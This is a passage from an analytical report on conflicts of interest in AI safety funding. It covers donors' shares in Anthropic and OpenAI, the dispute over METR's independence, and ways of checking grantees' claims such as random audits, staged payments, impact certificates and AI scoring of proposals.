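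Telling decision-makers about a conflict may also have no effect. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), by Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at a medical journal, covering about 1,500 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw authors' declared conflicts gave almost the same average ratings as reviewers who did not. The trial covered authors' conflicts, often with drug companies, and not reviewers' friendships. Even so, a funder shouldn't assume that an approver who reads about a tie will know how to allow for it.

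None of these experiments involved grantmakers choosing projects, so they can't show whether Coefficient's approvers correct too little or too much. The evidence is stronger for making conflicts avoidable and for adding a second judge than for a warning alone. Coefficient's lawyers can already require independent review, among other measures, but nobody outside Coefficient knows how often they do.

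### Recusals and breaches that nobody can count

Funders rarely publish information about recusals. The LTFF's draft policy kept them private so that managers could step aside without making their past relationships public. Coefficient doesn't publish how many conflicts its investigators declare or what its lawyers recommend. There seems to be no public record of any AI safety funder disciplining someone for hiding a conflict, though EA Funds' provisional policy allowed it to remove a manager and seek the return of a grant in severe cases. The lack of a record could mean that breaches are rare, or that funders handle them privately or don't notice them.

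Published results occasionally allow a partial check. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* named nine of the round's twelve recommenders. Two of the six in the main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were the chief executive and president of MIRI, an applicant in the round. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, but only $46,000 came from the main track, and the rest came from a separate track with three other recommenders.

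The figures are what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares had recused themselves, but they don't prove it, because SFF published totals for each track rather than for each recommender. The announcement marked two grants that recommenders wanted to disown publicly, but it didn't mention conflicts. Nobody outside SFF can do even this partial check on the three anonymous recommenders.

The downside of avoiding conflicts is equally hard to measure. Scott Alexander gave a rare hint in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). His grants programme, which covers many subjects besides AI, received 654 applications and funded 42. He wrote that some great ideas among the rest went unfunded because of "complicated conflicts of interest", but he did not say how many. This supports Habryka's point that caution can leave good projects unfunded, although some of those applicants may have found money elsewhere.

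A funder could publish much more without identifying anyone. It could report, for example, that investigators declared a conflict on 60 of last year's 300 grants, and that its lawyers required an independent reviewer for 15 of them and recusal for five. Donors would then know whether the policy ever led to anything beyond telling an approver about the conflict. If the funder also compared the outcomes of those 60 grants with the rest, it could begin to see whether its safeguards were strong enough.

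Those figures would still leave out conflicts that nobody declared. To look for these, an outside auditor could take a random sample of grants and ask both investigators and grantees, in confidence, how well they knew each other. If the auditor checked 50 grants and found no undeclared ties, the funder could be fairly confident that fewer than about 6 percent of its grants had any, provided people answered honestly.

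## What changes when the money comes from AI company shares?

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people and foundations that own shares in AI companies, and some of it pays for research into whether those companies' models are dangerous. If a grantee finds a serious problem and customers or regulators react, the donor may lose money. An auditor who asked investigators and grantees about their friendships could still miss this conflict of interest.

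The loss on the shares could easily exceed the grant. If a foundation holds $8 billion of a company's shares and a critical report lowers the price by 1 percent, the foundation loses $80 million, which is more than Coefficient Giving's three-year grant of $68 million to Epoch AI. Pledging to give the shares away doesn't remove the conflict, because the loss then falls on the causes the donor supports. Even an unselfish donor might think that a damaging report would do the field more harm than good, because it would leave less money for grants.

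### Who holds the shares

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures provides most of Coefficient's money, was one of its earliest investors. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* estimate that the stake would be worth billions. Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, wrote on X that Good Ventures' shares in the company were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and made up most of its portfolio (Bass, 2026). The *Times* estimate is consistent with the $7.7 billion figure but doesn't confirm it.

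Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The size of his current stake does not appear to be public. Since Moskovitz now gives to SFF as well, SFF and Coefficient both rely heavily on early investors in Anthropic.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In May 2026 NDTV reported a Bloomberg estimate that each owned slightly under 1 percent of the company, worth almost $8 billion, which would put the seven pledges at about $45 billion. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* used a *Forbes* estimate of about 1.8 percent each, roughly double, so outsiders can't know the total precisely. Many employees have also signed donation pledges, but nobody can force them to honour these. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*,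 told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first, though he expected the founders to follow through eventually.

Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's founders can give away 80 percent of their shares without losing voting control of the company. A charity could therefore end up owning a large stake in a company that its donor still runs.

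Anthropic has also pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported after the listing. The shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing's valuation of $1.5 trillion, are to go to a new Public Benefit Fund. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site, noted that Anthropic's announcement in October didn't explain who would govern the fund. If Anthropic's managers chose the fund's grantmakers, the company could be paying for research on itself through AI safety grants.

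The OpenAI Foundation has closer ties to OpenAI than Moskovitz and Tallinn have to Anthropic. It received about a quarter of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, and it appoints the company's board. If a grantee finds a problem at Anthropic, Moskovitz and Tallinn can only complain or sell their shares. The foundation could order OpenAI to fix a problem its grantee found, but it would also have to answer for having let the problem arise.

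Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that going public would let Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders put $370 billion into philanthropy. If they spent 10 percent of that each year, all causes together would receive $37 billion annually. Five percent of that annual total would match the $1.85 billion that Manifund's thirteen funders reported or planned for AI safety in 2026.

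Such a budget would also depend on share prices. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but by November 28 its value had fallen towards $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. A charity that had planned its grants around the first figure would have had to cut them sharply.

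### Do donors steer grants?

A donor who owns shares in an AI company could tell a grantmaker what not to fund. Good Ventures' preferences affect which grants it pays for, as Forethought found. But there is no public evidence that Good Ventures, Tallinn or any other shareholder has blocked a grant to protect Anthropic.

In a September 2026 interview, Smith told Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that some people saw Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders have no way to test his denial. Coefficient's investigators must declare their own financial interests, but that requirement doesn't address a donor's interests. Coefficient could offer some evidence by publishing how many of its AI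 recommendations Good Ventures had turned down, and for what kinds of reasons.

The Public Benefit Fund and employees' gifts may create more opportunities for donors to steer research than Good Ventures does, because the donors would work at the company the research is about. For example, a manager at Anthropic who gives to an evaluator might later have to respond to that evaluator's report.

### Do grantees censor themselves?

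Grantees may soften their criticism of AI companies even without pressure from donors. Suppose a research group gets $2 million a year from Anthropic shareholders and is about to publish a harsh report on the company. If the group's director thinks the report has a 10 percent chance of ending this funding, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing one researcher. The director might cut the harshest paragraph even if the donors would have welcomed it.

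Nobody outside the group would know that a paragraph had been left out, so this is very hard to study. The best documented example is METR's admission that worry about companies' future cooperation affected how it drafted and redacted a report, though the worry was about access rather than money. No grantee seems to have publicly made a comparable admission about its donors' shares.

People in AI safety do criticise Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the standards group Guidelight, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns.

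This is good evidence against a general silence, but weaker evidence about people whose salaries depend on Anthropic's shareholders, because many of the protesters probably had no grant to lose. A better test would compare what evaluators write about the same fault at Anthropic and at OpenAI. If those who received more money from Anthropic's shareholders were consistently gentler on Anthropic, self-censorship would be one likely explanation. Another would be that the shareholders had chosen to fund evaluators who already thought well of the company.

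### Do donors choose people who agree with them?

Selection of this kind can distort a field even when everyone in it is honest. Suppose 20 research groups are equally good. Ten think AI companies should stop building more powerful models, and ten think the companies should continue carefully. If donors fund two of the first ten and eight of the second, 80 percent of the funded groups will favour continuing, compared with half of the original 20. A reader who counted the funded groups' opinions would overestimate support for continuing among all 20.

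Holly Elmore has accused Coefficient of something like this. Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and has said that Coefficient doesn't fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient does not appear to have answered the accusation directly, but in a statement for the Transformer article that reported it, Coefficient said it was increasingly working with donors other than Good Ventures. The refusal alone can't show Coefficient's motive, since a grantmaker might also turn the group down because it doubts that protests work, or disagrees with the group's aims for reasons unconnected to anyone's shares.

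Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would receive little of the money from Anthropic's shares. MIRI wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligent AI, which would be disastrous for Anthropic's value. Yet SFF, whose main backer, Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, recommended about $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025. Other donors may still avoid funding groups that threaten the value of their shares, but this example shows that owning shares doesn't necessarily lead donors to do so.

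Employees' gifts could produce selection on a larger scale. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has written that employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. Thousands of employees could each give to groups whose work they know and like, without coordinating or meaning to protect their employer. Groups whose ideas were already popular inside Anthropic would probably grow fastest.

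In 2025 Coefficient called for other funders to enter AI safety, partly to correct its own blind spots. But if many of the new donors work at Anthropic and follow Coefficient's advice, they may put more money behind the same judgements rather than bring new points of view.

### Which grantees refuse the money?

METR has tightened its published rule on donations from people at AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder Beth Barnes said METR was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026 METR refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, though it told Transformer that in practice it had been operating under much tighter restrictions. According to its website, METR now refuses all donations "made by or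 at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, takes a different approach. It states on its website that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but that it also has funding and contracts from large AI companies such as Google. It worked with OpenAI to create a mathematics benchmark. Readers who know about these ties can take them into account, but they have no obvious way to decide how much weight to give them.

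| Organisation | Position in March 2026 | Change since then |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refused money from AI companies, their executives and some close contacts | Now refuses money from any frontier AI company employee |
| Epoch AI | Accepted money from AI companies | None apparent |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | No published policy on gifts from AI company employees | None apparent |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refused money from frontier AI companies and their employees | None apparent |

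Groups without a published policy may still turn down gifts privately. But donors and readers can't tell whether such a group has considered the problem, and its staff would have to decide what to do after a large gift had already been offered.

The stricter rules cover people who work at AI companies but not people who only own shares in them, such as Moskovitz and Tallinn. Tarbell publishes *Transformer*, whose main funder is Coefficient, as *Transformer* disclosed in its article on Anthropic's donors. METR's rule also might not apply to money that passes through a pooled fund. If an Anthropic employee gave to a fund and its managers then chose METR, the employee wouldn't have directed the gift.

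According to Bak-Coleman, the independence guidelines that evaluators share through the AI Evaluator Forum allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A nonprofit may not know what all its donors own, but it could ask the largest ones.

### The dispute over METR

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators "such as METR" permanent access like an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Critics soon questioned whether METR was independent enough for this role.

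Bass posted his attack two days later and called for a congressional investigation. He argued that Good Ventures' wealth depends on Anthropic and that Good Ventures pays for most of the organisations around METR, so METR can't risk harming the company. He said METR was on "Anthropic's payroll".

METR's account of its funding contradicts this. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It names many donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and The Audacious Project, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient. However, it also names SFF's recommendations and Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, and Coefficient's money has reached it through RAND. Some of its money therefore probably comes from Anthropic's early investors through other organisations. METR doesn't publish how much, so outsiders can't tell whether a fall in Anthropic's share price would cause it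 serious trouble.

Gyges made a more careful case on September 16, pointing to METR's social ties to AI companies' staff and the free tokens METR gets from those companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models, so free tokens save METR money. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so it would be odd to call tokens for testing a gift. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and that part looks more like a donation.

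Gyges also thought METR was too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's more than 5,000. And Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article that treats METR as financially independent, similarly argued that METR had come to depend on companies' permission instead of their money.

Anthropic went ahead in October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions and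 whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it used that right.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is alarming to anyone worried about losing control of AI. But it came out two weeks before the listing, when investors might have been pleased that the company was speeding up, so it can't show whether METR would publish a finding that was plainly bad for Anthropic's share price.

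One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job at the time, as Bak-Coleman pointed out, linking to METR's own disclosures. The question on the forum's checklist covers only whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, so METR could correctly answer "No". A possible job at Anthropic could easily matter more to an individual evaluator than a distant donor's shareholdings.

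In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) had argued for less reliance on evaluators' judgement. She warned that nobody can develop good safety standards if the evidence stays hidden, because the science of measuring these risks is still immature. More published evidence would also make METR's independence matter less, since others could check its reasoning, which the redactions in November kept them from doing.

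On the public evidence, Bass's claim about the payroll is wrong, and Gyges's point about access is the strongest of the criticisms. METR can replace a donor who objects to a report, but it can't see what happens inside Anthropic without the company's permission.

### Reasons to take the money

Some shareholders want to hear bad news. Moskovitz told the *New York Times* that he and his wife had invested in Anthropic to promote safety, and he has repeatedly said in public that he worries the company and its rivals are moving too fast. Someone who thinks AI might kill their children has a stronger reason to want accurate warnings than to protect a share price. But a donor who also believes Anthropic is the most careful company may be more interested in warnings about OpenAI than in warnings about Anthropic.

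Selling shares weakens the financial conflict. If the foundation with $8 billion of shares sold nine-tenths of them and bought a broad mix of other investments, a 1 percent fall in the company's share price would cost it $8 million instead of $80 million. Its grants would also be less exposed to a collapse in AI shares. But the foundation would gain less from any later rise, and a donor who expects Anthropic to keep growing may see that as money taken from future grantees. Selling does less to reduce the founders' conflict, because their jobs and reputations depend on the company whatever they own.

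Refusing the money can also leave research undone. Barnes wrote that the main limit on METR's work was hiring, and that its fundraising had to keep up with the very high pay at AI companies. METR's rule now excludes thousands of potential donors who understand its work unusually well. If a group turns down a $5 million gift that would have paid for ten researchers, and nobody else replaces the money, the public loses their findings.

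AI companies already do most evaluations of their models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the public reports that companies release with new models. The companies ran 68 percent of them internally. Outside evaluators ran the remaining 166 or so, and AI companies had helped to fund some of these evaluators. The rest of the outside evaluators' funding came largely from a small group of charities, companies and governments. The study could count only what was disclosed.

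If philanthropists don't pay for evaluations of an AI company, the company may pay for them itself. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, though Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. A grant from an independent foundation that owns some Anthropic shares probably creates a weaker conflict of interest than a contract with Anthropic, because the foundation has other assets and aims.

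How much the source of the money matters also depends on what the money pays for. If an Anthropic employee funds a new technique for detecting deception in language models, other researchers can test it. If the same employee funds an assessment of Anthropic based on confidential documents, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. METR's strict rule makes sense for an organisation that does such assessments, but a group that publishes its code and data could reasonably accept the employee's gift and disclose it.

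## Which ways of paying and checking rely less on the grantee's word?

When a grantee publishes its code and data, a funder can check some of the grantee's claims without asking the grantee anything. For the other claims, the funder has to change how it checks grants or when it pays for them.

### Random audits

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend worked out when it is worth paying to check what people say about their own results. In his model, a lender can learn how a borrower's business has done only by paying for an inspection. Borrowers are tempted to understate their earnings, so the lender sets a fixed repayment and inspects only those who say they can't make it. Grantees are tempted to overstate their results, so a funder should inspect favourable reports and can usually believe unfavourable ones. Townsend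 also found that inspecting at random can work better than inspecting every suspicious case.

Suppose a grantee gains $80,000 by exaggerating, and a grantee who is caught loses that gain and a further $400,000 in later funding. If an audit always detects exaggeration and the chance of an audit is *p*, exaggerating is worth, on average:

(1 − *p*) × $80,000 − *p* × $400,000 = $80,000 − *p* × $480,000

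This is negative when *p* is above 80/480, or about 17 percent. A fund with 80 favourable reports would therefore have to audit 14 of them. If each audit took 50 hours, roughly what the anonymous critics spent on Redwood Research, the 14 audits would take 700 hours, compared with 4,000 for all 80.

If an audit detected only half of all exaggerations, the fund would have to audit more reports, a third of the total. It would also have to audit more often when grantees expect little further money. A grantee with only $40,000 of later funding at stake would gain from exaggerating unless the chance of an audit was above two-thirds. A researcher who is about to leave for a job at an AI company and wants no more grants would gain on average from exaggerating at any audit rate below 100 percent, though exaggerating may also be worth less to this researcher. The fund could lower the necessary rate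 to 44 percent by holding back $100,000 of the grant until the end.

Random audits would also give a funder information it can't get by waiting for grantees to reapply. In the earlier example, 42 of the 80 favourable reports came from failed projects, but the funder didn't know this. Auditing 14 of those 80 reports at random would turn up about seven failures, so the funder could estimate that about half of its favourable reports were wrong. With so few audits, though, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

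No AI safety funder seems to have announced random audits. One obstacle is that an auditor can check whether a team ran an experiment, but not whether the project was "a major success". Grantees who expected audits might write vaguer reports, so the funder would need to agree on specific goals with them at the start. The auditor might also be a friend of the grantee, and a grantmaker who likes the grantee might be reluctant to cut off its funding whatever the auditor found.

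### Paying in stages

A funder can also pay part of a grant later, on conditions, as Coefficient Giving does with its largest AI safety grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs.

These are reasonable conditions for a new organisation, which may not find as many good researchers as it hopes. Coefficient can check hiring from a payroll without relying on Resolution's opinion of its own progress. But the conditions measure how fast Resolution grows, not the quality of its research. A laboratory could fill every post and use all its computers while pursuing an idea that doesn't work. A laboratory a few people short of a hiring target would also have a reason to lower its standards. The condition on computing power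 is probably harder to check, because the people asking for more are the ones who best understand how much the research needs. Resolution has not published the thresholds or said who decides whether it has met them.

A condition based on research quality would be hard to write. Resolution hopes to make progress on alignment or find evidence of why it is hard, so a failed approach could still be a useful result. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant, which also may not have left much time to design such a test. Resolution will use a small part of the unconditional money to make its own grants, and Coefficient will depend on Resolution's judgement as well as its reports for those.

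How much money staged payment saves depends on how well the check between stages detects failing projects. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $2 million each, of which 60 will fail, and pays the second million only after a favourable progress report. If 70 percent of the failing projects send favourable reports, as in the earlier example, the funder withholds $18 million of the $60 million in second payments to those projects. If a better check let through only 20 percent of them, the funder would withhold $48 million.

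Small funders can pay in stages informally. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a Manifund regrantor, gave $200,000 towards computing and other costs for several alignment research projects. According to Manifund's review of that year, Aschenbrenner gave another $200,000 two months later, after seeing the researchers' progress and learning that they still needed money. This took little extra work, but it depended on one regrantor's opinion of the progress.

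### Paying after the results are in

A funder that pays for finished work doesn't have to trust a proposal. It can offer a prize, as Open Philanthropy did in 2023 with $225,000 for essays about AI. It can also use *retroactive funding*, rewarding good work after the fact, often without promising a particular sum beforehand. In either case, researchers need another source of income until the money arrives.

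*Impact certificates* are meant to solve this problem. A certificate is a tradable claim on any later reward for a project. The project's founder sells shares in the certificate to investors to fund the work. If the project succeeds, a funder buys the shares for what it thinks the work was worth. If the project fails, the investors lose their money. Investors therefore have a reason to examine a proposal carefully, but once they own shares, they also gain from a flattering account of the results.

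In 2023 Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction market Manifold tried this with small forecasting-related projects. One investor paid $300 for all the shares in Max Morawski's plan to teach workshops on reasoning and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Morawski expected about ten students and got 60. The judges valued the project at $7,500, so the investor got back 25 times the stake.

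Most of the other investors did badly. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that five judges assessed 18 projects after about six months, and that the organisers offered to pay the median of the judges' valuations. At those prices, only Morawski's project made a profit. The organisers then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked. In all, investors had spent $33,220 on work that the organisers valued at between $21,125 and $31,125.

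The investors were also poor at predicting what the judges wanted. They put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising prediction markets, which the judges didn't see much need for. None of them invested in a news site about forecasts, because its founder had priced it at $20,000. The judges later valued it at $6,000. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, while Manifund, which ran the platform, gave it 7 out of 10 in its own review of the year.

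A larger round in 2024 was open to projects that Alexander had turned down for direct grants, so investors faced adverse selection. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. Five funders, including SFF and the LTFF, agreed to consider rewarding the successes in 2025. They would value each project as if it were a proposal certain to succeed. If a funder would pay $500,000 for a guaranteed result and a project had a 10 percent chance of producing it, investors could reasonably pay up to $50,000 for all the project's shares. There seems to be no public record of what the funders paid.

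By spring 2024, Manifund had still not found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. In another round, the best projects had raised no money from investors, so Manifund thought a simple prize would have worked as well. *What happened to impact markets*, a more recent account from Manifund, concludes that certificates aren't worth the complication at a small scale. Manifund still thinks they could be the best way to coordinate philanthropy at a large scale, though nobody signed up when the account's author proposed a conference session on the subject.

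That account proposes that founders set up companies instead of charities. Small funders could then buy ordinary shares, and large funders could later pay for good work or buy shares at a higher price. Manifund has used an investment round to judge one of its own grants. *Regranting in 2026* estimated that an organisation testing AI models for scheming had raised about $20 million from investors, which would imply a roughly tenfold return on an early Manifund grant. But investors may pay a high price because they expect the company to make money, so a high price is weak evidence that its tests make AI safer.

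Readers of *When you donate can matter more than where* discussed a simpler version, in which a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of which repays the small funder. Coefficient would see some results before it paid, and the small funder could use its money again. But small funders would do best by funding what they expect Coefficient to like, so they would be less likely to support good projects that it underrates.

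### Who decides what the results were worth?

Paying later doesn't help much if the judges rely on the grantee's account. For the 2024 round, Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* said it would send funders the project descriptions and the founders' own updates, which the funders would use to value the projects. In such a round, a founder's progress report helps determine how much funders pay. Manifund's *Verifying and Quantifying the Outcomes of Nonprofits*, a project proposal on the platform, warned that certificates could end up rewarding "fraudulent or outlandish claims".

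Personal and financial ties can also reappear at this stage. One project in the 2023 trial was an app that helped people decide how much to bet on Manifold. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's owners, invested in the app, judged it and was one of the final donors, and his company stood to benefit from it. Alexander disclosed this and decided not to worry, mainly because Chen was still giving away more than he gained.

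Using the median limited any one judge's influence. Four of the five judges recommended fairly small sums for a project to build a market in certificates for Indian journalism, while the fifth recommended $50,000. The median was $1,000, whereas the average would have been over $10,000. A biased judge would need allies to raise the median, but so would a judge who was right about an unusual project. The journalism project was also unfinished, so the judges had to guess its prospects, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander offered the project's backers a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if it succeeded.

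Even finished work can be very hard to value. Alexander calculated that Morawski's workshops might be worth $100,000 if a few students went on to give generously or do useful work, over 13 times the value the judges settled on. Everyone agreed that 60 students had come, so they could disagree only about what that was worth. The value of AI safety research is at least as open to disagreement.

### Public project pages

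Manifund's public pages let people with no role in a grant compare what a grantee promised with what it later reported. They also show some ties between donors and grantees. On the page for Lightcone, for example, one donor mentioned working for an organisation that had joint projects with Lightcone, and another, Thomas Larsen, added a conflict-of-interest note to a donation of at least $10,000.

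Publicity doesn't prevent grants between people who know each other. In its 2023 review, Manifund named two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Adam Gleave, who had funded researchers they used to mentor, and presented this as a strength because the regrantors knew the work well. A third, Joel Becker, had a conflict of interest with an applicant. He contributed no money but recommended the project to another regrantor, who gave it $41,700. Readers could learn about all three cases, but they couldn't tell how good the projects were.

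Public updates are still the grantee's own words. The same review judged that Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, had made good progress "according to the updates he sends" to the regrantor who funded him. Outsiders can challenge such an account only if they have the time and know enough about the work, and they may hold back if they hope for a grant from the same regrantor. Running an open platform also takes time, because Manifund's staff have to screen a constant flow of proposals.

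### What AI models can check

Software could do some of this reading. Manifund's evaluator, Manival, starts with a list of qualities that a grantmaker cares about, such as the team's expertise. As Nottingham explained, an AI search tool looks online for information about each quality and returns a score with reasons. A language model then combines these results into an overall score from 0 to 10. Nottingham expected Manival to be useful mainly for drawing attention to promising projects, not as something for grantmakers to defer to.

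Trevor Levin tried the Manival software on an applicant he knew and was surprised by the low score. It had taken off points because it found no information about the team's background, although there was plenty. Mistakes like this could be worst for newcomers, since a grantmaker is less likely to know them well enough to notice the error. Much of what a search finds about a small project will also be the project's own publicity.

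Applicants can also learn to write for the software. Nottingham suggested that they run their proposals through Manival to see what needed clarifying. This would help honest applicants, but it would also show others how to raise their scores. *Addressing a grant evaluation bottleneck in EA with an AI* describes a separate tool that helps applicants meet funders' expectations, which more than 100 people tried in its first five days.

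AI models are not yet good at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced safety researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. The other models scored as low as about 41 percent, and none was distinguishable from chance. They included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

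The researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals, which should worry funders almost as much. After they had talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68 percent on the judgements they felt strongly about. The 77 percent figure is for pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. When they were less sure, discussion didn't help. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, slightly more than SFF officially allows its recommenders. So a grantmaker's quick first impression may be worth little, and a short talk with a colleague could be a quick way to improve it.

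*TASTE* measures whether models agree with researchers, not whether the research would have worked. A model with a perfect score could therefore share all the researchers' blind spots. *TastyBench* compared models' judgements with how quickly papers gathered citations. The models did poorly, but the paper questions whether citations are a good measure of quality.

A model's choice between two proposals can also depend on which one comes first. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on 502 questions about research and engineering, each with two possible answers. It asked every question twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because many models change their answer when the order changes. A funder that used AI to compare applicants could easily do the same and ignore any preference that changed with the order.

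Models may do better at finding specific faults. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) added 42 kinds of fault, such as inflated budgets and unrealistic timetables, to six real British proposals. The AI reviewers easily noticed when a proposal no longer fitted the funder's call, but mostly missed faults that made it unclear. They found more faults when they read proposals section by section. A panel of five AI reviewers with different personalities did no better than one reading the whole proposal at once. Experienced human reviewers thought most of the AI comments were valid but too concerned with whether proposals followed the rules. Thorne and colleagues used a small model on their own computers to keep the proposals confidential, so the best current models might do considerably better.

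Checking that a proposal follows the rules is a narrow skill, but checking progress reports requires a similar one. Software could compare each report with the original goals and look for the papers and code it mentions. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* uses AI to set goals that suit this kind of check. One goal is met only if a government institute, AI laboratory or similar body takes a documented action that requires substantial resources and is explicitly based on the project's new work.

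If software read every report, it would have to catch only slightly more than one exaggeration in six to deter the grantee in the audit example. But if it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest reports, the grantees who wrote them could lose $400,000 each. Someone who is not a friend of the grantee would have to check each flag before the funder acted on it.

### Which problem each method reduces

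| Method | Slanted reports | Partial judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Yes, if the grantee wants more grants | Yes, if the auditor has no ties | Vague claims are hard to audit |
| Later payments tied to hiring or computing needs | No | No | Rewards growth, whatever the quality |
| Later payments tied to an outside review | Yes | Yes, if the grantmaker doesn't choose the reviewer | Reviewers may misjudge unusual work |
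| Prizes, retroactive funding and certificates | Only if judges look beyond the founder's updates | No, though a median of several judges helps | The value of finished work is still disputed |
| Public project pages | Somewhat | Somewhat, if funders disclose their ties | Few readers can judge the research |
| AI scoring of proposals | No | Possibly, if the score doesn't rely on insiders' opinions | Applicants can write for the software |
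| AI checks of reports against public records | Yes, for factual claims | No | False alarms and unpublished work |
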